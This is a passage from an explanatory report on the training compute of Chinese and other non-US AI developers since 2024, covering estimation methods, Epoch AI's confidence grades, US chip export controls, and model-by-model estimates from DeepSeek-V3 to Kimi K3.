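# Training compute of non-US AI developers since 2024 and what it implies for international competition

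## Training compute and the developers being compared

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. Most large language models released since 2024 took roughly between 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) and a few hundred times that to train. Developers seldom publish the total, so most public figures are outsiders' estimates, and most of those come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021.

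Interest in these figures is partly political. Training requires specialised chips, American companies design the best ones, and the US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. The amount of compute Chinese developers still use is one test of whether the restrictions limit them. Training compute is also a clue to which developers in China and elsewhere outside the United States can build the most capable models.

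### What the number counts

A language model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine its output. In pre-training, software splits a very large body of text into tokens, units that are often shorter than a word. The model predicts each next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Each token takes roughly the same number of operations per parameter, so the compute needed for pre-training grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. In post-training, the developer then tunes the model on chosen examples and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure uses its scores to adjust the parameters further.

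Many recent models, including most of the large Chinese ones, use a mixture-of-experts design, which contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters a token passes through are called active parameters, and training compute depends on these rather than on the total. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active, so calculating its training compute from all 235 billion would overstate it more than tenfold. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B uses all of its parameters for every token. It is less than twice the size of the Alibaba model, but Epoch AI puts its training compute about eight times higher, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP against 4.8 × 10²⁴.

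Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the part of its database documentation that explains how it counts compute, includes an earlier model's compute in the total for any model built on it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on its own DeepSeek-V3, is therefore counted at 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V3 accounts for 3.4 × 10²⁴ of that, which leaves about 0.6 × 10²⁴ for everything DeepSeek did on top. The documentation is not quite consistent about post-training. *Estimation* puts fine-tuning in a separate column, while Epoch AI's *Records* defines training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning. The difference hardly matters when post-training is a very small share of the total, but it matters more as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

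### Why compute is a proxy for capability

A model with more parameters can store more patterns, and a model trained on more tokens has more examples to learn them from. Increasing either takes more operations during training. Researchers have found that performance rises with compute in a fairly regular way, and they call the fitted curves scaling laws.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much of the progress in language models compute explains. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and regresses each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, on its training compute, release period and developer. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would take a model from 50% correct to about 69%. The regression attributes to compute 88%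 of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model in the last period, and 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best in the first.

Better methods shared across the field also helped, but much less. Mertens and colleagues estimate that these methods were worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the whole span, while the highest training compute in their data grew nearly 5,000-fold. Epoch AI's figures for Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 imply a rise of only about 260-fold, which is still far larger than 7.5-fold. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no firm or country is likely to keep a lead without superior access to compute.

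In the same regression, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, so compute alone is not a reliable measure of a model's capability. Among models from the same developer, one at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, after adjustment for release period. Between developers, Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times, though the largest advantages tend to be associated with small models and matter least at the frontier.

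The direction of the frontier result is more reliable than the percentages. The result is based on one test and a few leading models, and OpenAI has never published the GPT-4.5 parameter and token counts needed for the calculation. The sample also ends in March 2025, when reasoning models were only a few months old.

GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scores 125.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth of that compute and scores 136.5. Two years of improvements in methods and data more than made up for the smaller amount of compute. Compute is therefore a better guide to capability when comparing models of about the same date than models released years apart, and a twofold or threefold difference in compute is too small to show which of two models is better.

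Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else used. The weaker model's compute total excludes the operations used to train the stronger one, so some of what looks like efficiency may come from another developer's compute. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the possible contributors to a developer's advantage.

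### Final runs, research compute and chip stocks

Saying that a country is "behind on compute" can mean at least three different things, and public debate often switches between them.

| Quantity | What it covers | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | The run that produced one released model | FLOP |
| Research compute | All of a developer's research and development in a year: final runs, experiments, abandoned runs | FLOP per year |
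| Chip stock | All the AI chips that owners in a country hold, for any purpose | FLOP/s, or the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips |

The final run and research compute are measured in total operations (FLOP), while the chip stock is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of that. At 40%, ten thousand H100s would repeat the final run of DeepSeek-V3 in about ten days. The Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, which Epoch AI rates at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, would in principle need three and a half hours. No developer could split the job up that finely, but a modest final run is still weak evidence of a small chip stock. It is equally weak evidence about research compute, since a developer may have used many times as much compute on earlier experiments.

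A large national stock of chips does not imply a large training run, because many companies share the chips and use a good part of them to serve customers. Developers can also use chips they don't own. When a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia, its research compute increases but China's chip stock does not change. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of them rent out a good deal of it.

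The public evidence is much better for final runs than for the other two. Epoch AI has a separate dataset on the total compute leading developers use for research and customers combined, but it covers only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, and no Chinese developers. This is a large part of why comparisons between China and the United States rely so heavily on final training runs, even where research compute would be more informative.

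### How far Epoch AI's records reach

Epoch AI's database is the closest thing to a shared record of training compute, but it is still incomplete. Epoch AI's *Records* counts 3,731 models and gives a training compute figure for 1,429 of them, or 38%.

Each entry also has a confidence grade. "Confident" means that the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate nine times out of ten; for "likely" the factor is 10, and for "speculative" it is 31. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from about 5 × 10²³, less than Llama 2 70B used in 2023, to nearly the 5 × 10²⁶ estimated for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run.

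Model selection is a second problem, and it particularly affects China. Many of Epoch AI's trends use only "notable" models, which meet at least one criterion, such as high citations, wide use or a large training cost. Chinese models have historically been less likely to qualify, so Epoch AI dropped this requirement for its January 2025 study of Chinese compute and used its wider database. Its table of notable models with compute figures, which runs to September 2025, includes none from MiniMax, Meituan or Xiaomi, although all three train their own large models.

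In the database, "frontier" refers to compute, not capability. The cut-off is the top ten models by training compute at the time of release in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), and the top five in *Records*.

### The developers and their countries

Nine Chinese developers matter most for the comparison. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou. Moonshot (the Kimi models), MiniMax and Z.ai are start-ups. Z.ai was called Zhipu until 2025, and its GLM models have roots at Tsinghua University. The other five are large technology companies with businesses besides AI: Alibaba (the Qwen models), ByteDance (Doubao and Seed), Tencent (Hunyuan), the delivery company Meituan (LongCat) and the phone and car maker Xiaomi (MiMo). Huawei and Baidu also train large models.

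There are fewer developers outside China and the United States. Mistral, in France, is the best-known European developer. South Korean developers include Naver and LG AI Research, and Japan has several smaller ones. State-backed bodies develop most models in the Gulf, including Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which trained the Falcon models, and the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority.

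The most workable way to sort developers by country is by where their ultimate parent company is based, regardless of where the chips are. DeepSeek would still count as Chinese if it trained a model in Singapore. Epoch AI uses a looser rule, recording every country "associated with the developing organization(s)", so one model can be listed under two countries.

Google DeepMind is hard to assign to one country. Its head office is in London, its parent company, Alphabet, is based in California, and Epoch AI lists it under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Epoch AI's statement that every model at the frontier of capability since 2023 was developed in the United States is true only if Google DeepMind counts as American. Its Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 154.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released five days earlier, scores 150.2. Under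 the headquarters rule, Google DeepMind counts as American, which makes sense here because Alphabet controls the budget and the chips. But the rule understates Britain's role, because a good deal of the research happens in London.

The rule also does not distinguish whose operations went into a model. Epoch AI's table lists 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Saudi authority's ALLaM adapted 70B, but about three-quarters of that is compute Meta used to train Llama 2 70B, the model ALLaM started from.

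### US chip controls, 2022–2026

The export rules relevant to a model are those in force when its developer was acquiring chips, often a year or more before the model's release. The first broad controls date from October 2022, when *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment. The bureau tightened the rules in October 2023. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, the new version covered chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the earlier thresholds, as well as overseas companies with headquarters in China.

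These companies could no longer buy the chips abroad, but they could rent them. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* explains that the rules governed where a chip went, not who used it. A customer in Shenzhen could therefore lawfully use chips in a Malaysian data centre. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to extend licensing worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May, days before the rule was due to take effect, that it would not enforce it, and data centres in Singapore and elsewhere kept growing.

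President Trump then loosened controls on one product around the end of 2025, allowing Nvidia to sell China the H200, a strong chip though not its best. The Commerce Department has issued licences case by case since the spring of 2026. But the US tightened controls on remote access with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, which requires licences for data centres providing significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule has its own headquarters test, which covers any company whose ultimate parent is based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

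## How a training run is estimated from published figures

Outsiders estimate training compute in different ways, depending on what the developer has published. If the developer gives the model's size and the amount of training data, they can calculate the number of operations from those figures. If it gives the number of chips and the training time, they can calculate how many operations those chips could have performed. If it gives none of these figures, they can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute they know. Epoch AI prefers to calculate from model size and training data where it can, because a calculation from chips usually requires guessing utilization, the share of peak speed that the run achieved.

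### Counting the operations

For a language model, the count reduces to a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model calculates its prediction. The chip multiplies one number by each active parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. In the backward pass, the training procedure works back through the model's layers to find out how to adjust each parameter. This takes about twice as much work as the forward pass, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. At each layer, the chip has to calculate how the error depends on that layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs to continue to the layer before. Each calculation takes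 about two operations per parameter, which makes four for the backward pass and six in total. Adjusting the parameters adds almost nothing per token, because it happens only once for a large batch of tokens.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives both inputs, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI's figure is 3.4 × 10²⁴, about 3% higher.

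The formula leaves out some of the computation in attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier tokens in the same text, because that computation multiplies tokens by each other without using any parameters. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 250 billion training operations per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion from the formula. That would raise the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

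Their speed measurements show that the difference comes from attention. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, and each chip performed either 385 trillion or 432 trillion operations a second, depending on how attention is counted. That is 250 billion or 280 billion operations per token. The higher count includes unnecessary comparisons of each token with later ones, which account for the extra 30 billion operations. Comparisons with earlier tokens must take about the same number, and subtracting them from 250 billion leaves 220 billion, almost exactly what the formula predicts. The formula is therefore accurate for the operations it covers, and DeepSeek-V3's total ranges from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP depending on how attention is treated.

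### Calculating from chips and time

The calculation from hardware is another multiplication:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × time × utilization

Chips run below their peak speed because memory often can't supply numbers as fast as the chip can multiply them, chips wait for data from one another over the network, and developers can't always divide the work evenly. The evidence for the usual range of 30–50% of peak speed is fairly limited. When Epoch AI broke down the growth of training compute into its causes, only 22 models in its data had utilization estimates.

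For DeepSeek-V3, the calculation can be reversed to find utilization from the operation count. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips to comply with US export rules. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training. An H800 peaks at about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at full speed the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies 35% utilization. Including attention raises this to 39%, which matches the 38.9% that Zhao and colleagues report.

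The training time agrees as well. At 272.8 billion tokens a day, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, and 54 days on 2,048 chips is about 2.67 million chip-hours. All these figures come from DeepSeek, so their agreement is not independent verification. But if DeepSeek had understated the run, it would have had to adjust its token count, chip-hours and speed to match across two papers published five months apart. The hours cover only the final training run, and DeepSeek says its total excludes earlier research and tests of design choices.

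Training compute is harder to estimate for A.X K2, a model that the South Korean company SK Telecom built under a government programme. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes pre-training on 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, but doesn't give the utilization. A B200 peaks at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the cluster could have performed about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time at full speed. At the 35% utilization implied for DeepSeek-V3, it would have performed about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

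The same report gives 33 billion active parameters and about 8.2 trillion pre-training tokens. Counting operations from these figures gives 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third less.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | A.X K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 33 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 8.2 trillion |
| Operation count | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 2.66 million (H800) | 0.86 million (B200) |
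| Maximum at 16-bit peak speed | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Implied utilization | 35% | 23% |

Much of the disagreement over A.X K2 probably comes from work that the chips did twice. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them takes a lot of memory. SK Telecom discarded most of these results and recalculated them when needed. It found this faster overall because each chip could then process more text at a time. Repeating the forward pass raises the number of operations per parameter from six to about eight. At eight operations, the chips performed about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 31% of their peak, which is within the usual range. SK Telecom also estimates that a component it added to stabilise training reduced speed by about 5%.

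The lower figure, 1.6 × 10²⁴, is the better comparison with DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴, because the repeated operations added nothing to the model's training. An outsider who knew only the chips and the dates would have overestimated A.X K2's training compute by about half, even with a reasonable assumption about utilization.

Peak speed is also easy to get wrong, because manufacturers list several peaks for the same chip. Some apply only when many of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them, and Epoch AI considers these peaks relevant only to running a finished model. Peak speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. The H800 and B200 are about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and DeepSeek and SK Telecom trained largely in 8-bit. DeepSeek's 39% is a share of the 16-bit peak, and would be about 19% of the 8-bit peak. Applying 35% to the B200's 8-bit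 peak would put A.X K2 at 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the operation count.

Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. This seems reasonable as far as the model's learning is concerned, since Zhao and colleagues found that 8-bit training reduced accuracy by less than 0.25% relative to 16-bit in DeepSeek's tests on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. But chips can do 8-bit operations faster, so two runs with the same training compute may have needed very different numbers of chip-hours, and a developer that moves to 8-bit arithmetic can train a larger model on the chips it already has.

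### Inferring compute from test scores

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish parameter counts, token counts or training hardware for their main models. For its January 2025 study of Chinese training compute, Epoch AI therefore used benchmark scores to estimate the compute used to train 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI starts with models whose training compute is known, such as Llama 3 and Mistral Large, and their scores on many benchmarks. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the score of the model being estimated. To check the fit, it leaves out some scores and sees whether the results remain reasonable. Finally, it takes into account anything else it knows about the developer's computing resources.

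An estimate from benchmark scores gives the compute that a typical known model would have needed to reach the same scores. If the unknown model learned three times as efficiently, the estimate is three times too high. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 outscores GPT-4 with about a sixth of the compute, so a curve fitted to models as efficient as GPT-4 would have overestimated its compute at least sixfold. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curve to similar models. For its estimates of leading models from 2024, it used only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

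High scores also make the estimate less reliable, because the curve of score against compute flattens as a model approaches full marks. In Mertens and colleagues' regression on MMLU-Pro, a rise from 50% to 52% corresponds to about 1.3 times the compute, and a rise from 95% to 97% to nearly five times. A small fluctuation in a test result can therefore change the estimate a lot, which is one reason to combine many benchmarks.

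The estimates also can't be used to study how compute affects performance, because they already assume a relationship between the two. Epoch AI labels them so that researchers can exclude them. It left the 11 estimates out of its main database at the time because they were more speculative than most. Adding them to the study of Chinese compute made no noticeable difference to the main results.

Compute can sometimes be estimated from what a developer says about cost. Anthropic has indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI estimated a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch had even less evidence for Claude Opus 4, so it reasoned from the probable compute of smaller Claude models. In the same June 2025 list, ByteDance's Doubao-pro has a high-precision estimate of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on its parameter count and dataset size.

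In international comparisons, the compute estimates for American models are often the less reliable ones. Many Chinese developers publish their models' parameters and describe the training in a technical report, though there are exceptions, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The leading American developers mostly don't. In a comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with a Claude model, nearly all the uncertainty is in the estimate for Claude.

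### What the confidence grades mean

Epoch AI has defined its three confidence grades as 90% ranges since June 2024, according to its *Changelog*. An estimate's grade depends on which facts the estimator had to assume.

| Grade | Error in either direction | Range for an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ | The developer reports all the inputs, or all except utilization |
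| Likely | 10 times | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | An important detail is missing, such as the number format |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ | The main inputs are guesses within a credible range |

A missing utilization figure adds little error, because most large runs fall between 30% and 50%. The number format can matter more. The developers of MedBERT, a small medical language model, reported training on one chip for a week but did not report the format, which could change the estimate fourfold. Epoch AI therefore uses MedBERT as an example of a "likely" estimate. Its example of a speculative estimate is GPT-4, for which it relied on secondhand reports about the chips and training time.

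The grades are rather coarse. By these rules DeepSeek-V3 belongs in the top category, which allows a threefold error, although different ways of counting its operations give totals that differ by only about a quarter. Each model also gets a single grade for compute, parameters and dataset size, based on whichever is least certain, so a model with a well-documented compute total can get a poor grade because the size of its dataset is in doubt.

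Comparing two models makes the error larger. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the ratio between two "confident" estimates is accurate to within a factor of about 4.7. For two "likely" estimates the factor is about 26, and for two "speculative" ones about 130. These margins probably overstate the uncertainty in the roughly sixfold difference between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. Taken literally, they would allow the whole difference to be estimation error, but at the bottom of its speculative range GPT-4 would have used less compute than Llama 2 70B, a much weaker model. Still, a twofold gap between a well-documented Chinese model and an undocumented American one is only weak evidence that their training compute differed.

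### What can be wrong with a single estimate

An undisclosed token count is the simplest problem, because the operation count is proportional to the number of tokens. Guessing from models of similar size doesn't help much. A.X K2 has 33 billion active parameters and was trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, while DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion and was trained on 14.8 trillion. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has only 22 billion active parameters, but Epoch AI's compute figure for it implies about 36 trillion tokens. A guess based only on size could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and possibly four.

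Published dataset sizes can also mislead. SK Telecom collected about 16.2 trillion tokens of candidate text but trained on only about half of them because it lacked the compute and time to use them all. Treating the whole collection as training data would roughly double the compute estimate. The estimate can be too low if a developer reports only unique tokens but trains on some of them more than once.

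Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate, because the model first has to generate the responses it learns from. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes another six. To calculate the total, an outsider needs the number of prompts, the number of responses per prompt and the average response length, but developers rarely publish all three.

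SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* lists roughly 100,000 post-training prompts, with 16 responses per prompt. Even if every response had filled the model's entire 128,000-token context, this would have added only about 3% to the pre-training total, not counting the extra computation for attention. DeepSeek-V3's post-training was smaller still, at 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours. Leaving out post-training makes no practical difference for either model. DeepSeek-R1's additional training, however, was nearly a fifth of V3's total, according to Epoch AI's figures. For newer models with much more reinforcement learning, an operation count based on pre-training alone could be seriously too low, and developers often don't publish enough to correct it.

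Chip-hours are a poor substitute when estimating the compute used in reinforcement learning. Generating responses takes most of the time when the model is a large mixture-of-experts, and the chips often do it inefficiently. SK Telecom increased its generation speed by 60% just by changing how it divided the work among chips. The usual assumption of 30–50% utilization comes from pre-training and may be much too high for reinforcement learning.

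Attention takes more computation on long inputs, because each token has more earlier tokens to relate to. DeepSeek-V3 used about 30 billion operations per token for attention at an input length of 4,096 tokens. The same design would use about 960 billion at 32 times that length, over four times as many as all the other operations combined. But developers usually do only a little pre-training on long texts, near the end. This stage took DeepSeek 119,000 chip-hours, about 4% of the total. SK Telecom used about 0.36 trillion tokens in this stage for A.X K2, also about 4% of its pre-training data. Even if attention took as much computation per token as in DeepSeek-V3, this would have added little more than a tenth to A.X K2's total computation.

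Some newer designs avoid most of this computation. At the end of pre-training, SK Telecom switched A.X K2 to sparse attention, which relates each token to only 2,048 selected tokens, however long the text is. Without such a design, long responses could make the formula inaccurate for reinforcement learning, the part of training that outsiders know least about.

Reused base models cause a different kind of error. DeepSeek-R1's figure includes all of V3's compute, so adding the two to get DeepSeek's total would count the V3 run twice. Epoch AI removed separately fine-tuned models from its study of Chinese compute for this reason. If a developer doesn't say that it started from an earlier model, an estimate based on the new training alone will miss most of the compute.

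The total leaves out the compute used to train and run teacher models. DeepSeek used outputs from a model in its R1 series to improve V3's reasoning, and SK Telecom used stronger open-source models, as well as its own models, to generate some of A.X K2's training text. A teacher the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need about 7 × 10²² FLOP to write a trillion tokens for A.X K2, which is less than 5% of A.X K2's pre-training compute. But training such a teacher takes about twice as much compute as A.X K2's pre-training.

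There is no obvious way to divide a teacher model's training compute among all the models that learn from it. In DeepSeek's case the division would be circular, because V3 learned from R1, which itself started from V3. Leaving out the teacher's compute is probably the best rule for measuring how much compute a developer used, though not for measuring how much went into the model's abilities.

### The revision of Grok 3

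In June 2025, Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 3, one of the largest known training runs. The database table *Compute-intensive models* gives the same figure, based on how long a cluster of 100,000 H100s was used for training and on xAI's statements about how its models compare with earlier ones. A later Epoch AI table lists 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a quarter less.

Small changes in assumptions can lower the estimate for Grok 3 from 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 3.5 × 10²⁶. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s would take about four and a half months to perform the higher number of operations and less than three and a half to perform the lower. Keeping the longer training time but assuming 30% utilization would also give the lower figure. The revision is well within the margin of error for an estimate graded "confident", and equals about two months of growth at the frontier's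 fivefold annual rate. But it changes the comparison with China, reducing Grok 3's estimated compute from about 135 times that of DeepSeek-V3 to about 103 times.

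## Chinese training runs from 2024 to 2026, model by model

The best-documented Chinese models of 2025 each took between 3 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek described in June 2026, took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July and may have taken up to twice as much, but a crucial input for that estimate is missing.

In the table, the estimates with a confidence grade come from Epoch AI. The operation counts are 6 × active parameters × tokens, using figures from the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) and DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A dash marks a missing input.

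| Model | Date | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI, confident |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 37 billion | V3's, plus post-training | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI, confident |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Apr 2025 | 22 billion | about 36 trillion (implied) | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI, likely |
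| Doubao-pro | by June 2025 | – | – | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI's June 2025 list, high precision |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Operation count |
| GLM-4.5 | Aug 2025 | – | – | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI, confident |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 37 billion | – | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI, confident |
| Qwen3-Max | Sept 2025 | – | – | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, speculative |
| GLM-4.6 | Sept 2025 | – | – | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI, likely |
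| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 32 billion | – | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI, likely |
| Kimi K2.5 | Feb 2026 | 32 billion | 15.5 + 15 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | Operation count |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | June 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Operation count |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Operation count |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | – | 1.0 × 10²⁵ if 16 trillion tokens | Operation count with an assumed input |

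### The cluster of 2025

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot used nearly the same amount of compute but divided it differently between model size and training data. Alibaba's model had fewer active parameters than DeepSeek's and Moonshot's and was trained on more than twice as many tokens. The largest total in this group is only 1.6 times the smallest, which is well within the error of even a "confident" estimate, so the order within the group means very little.

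Several rows also repeat a pre-training run already counted in another row. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes that R1, V3.1 and V3.2 all kept V3's design, and that V4 was DeepSeek's first new architecture since V3. Epoch AI lists a figure for V3.1 that is only 6% above its figure for V3, and no figure for V3.2. GLM-4.6 has the same figure as GLM-4.5. The ten rows up to November 2025 probably represent only six large pre-training runs.

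Doubao-pro and Qwen3-Max are estimated to have used about seven and four times DeepSeek-V3's compute, which suggests that the cluster is not a ceiling imposed on China by US chip controls. The Qwen3-Max estimate is too uncertain to be strong evidence, but the Doubao-pro estimate is firmer. If it is right, ByteDance had by mid-2025 completed a run 2.6 times the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. That would mean the start-ups' runs were limited by their budgets, and that a large Chinese technology company could already train with considerably more compute.

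### Kimi K2.5 and the reuse of Kimi K2

Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, with 32 billion active parameters:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

For Kimi K2.5, it continued from K2 with about 15 trillion more tokens, this time a mixture of text and images. The model processes an image as a series of tokens, and each costs about as much as a text token:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

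K2.5's cumulative training compute is 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost double K2's. The two models have the same architecture and size, so an outsider judging by those alone would have missed nearly half of K2.5's compute.

Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning model that Moonshot released between the two, is harder to reconcile with these figures. Epoch AI's estimate of 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP leaves 1.2 × 10²⁴ for everything after K2's pre-training, or 40% of the pre-training total. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1's additional training was less than a fifth of V3's. Moonshot may have done that much reinforcement learning, but Epoch AI grades its estimate only "likely", so the difference could also come from Epoch AI's assumptions.

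Moonshot used about 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the three Kimi models, counting each stage once and assuming Epoch AI's figure for K2 Thinking is right. This leaves out K2.5's own post-training. Adding up the three models' totals would give 13.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but would count K2's pre-training three times.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The calculation for DeepSeek's largest model is simple, because *DeepSeek-V4* gives both inputs:

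6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

By the same formula, training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the V4-Pro run was about three times as large. Most of the increase came from data: DeepSeek used 2.2 times as many tokens and 1.3 times as many active parameters. V3 trained in 54 days on 2,048 chips. At the same speed, those chips would have needed more than five months to train V4-Pro.

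DeepSeek also pre-trained a smaller model, V4-Flash, on 32 trillion tokens. With only 13 billion active parameters, it took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than V3 did. This was a separate run, so DeepSeek used about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train the two models it released together.

V4-Pro's own total probably also exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, because an extra 3% would be enough and the formula leaves out post-training and part of the attention computation. In post-training, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, using example answers and then reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate them all through on-policy distillation, in which the model generates its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to each token. DeepSeek therefore had to run the specialists as well as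 the model it was training. If post-training took the same share of pre-training compute as R1's additional training did, V4-Pro's total would be about 1.14 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

These figures are for the preview version. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* also lists a general-release version from August 2026, and any training DeepSeek did between the two would add to these figures.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's launch post of 16 July 2026, *Kimi K3* (2026), listed 2.8 trillion total parameters for Kimi K3 and 16 active experts out of 896, experts being the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model. It did not give the number of active parameters, as DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* noted at the time. Moonshot published that number, 104 billion, later that month. Before then, an outsider might reasonably have estimated it at 50 billion by multiplying the total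 by 16/896.

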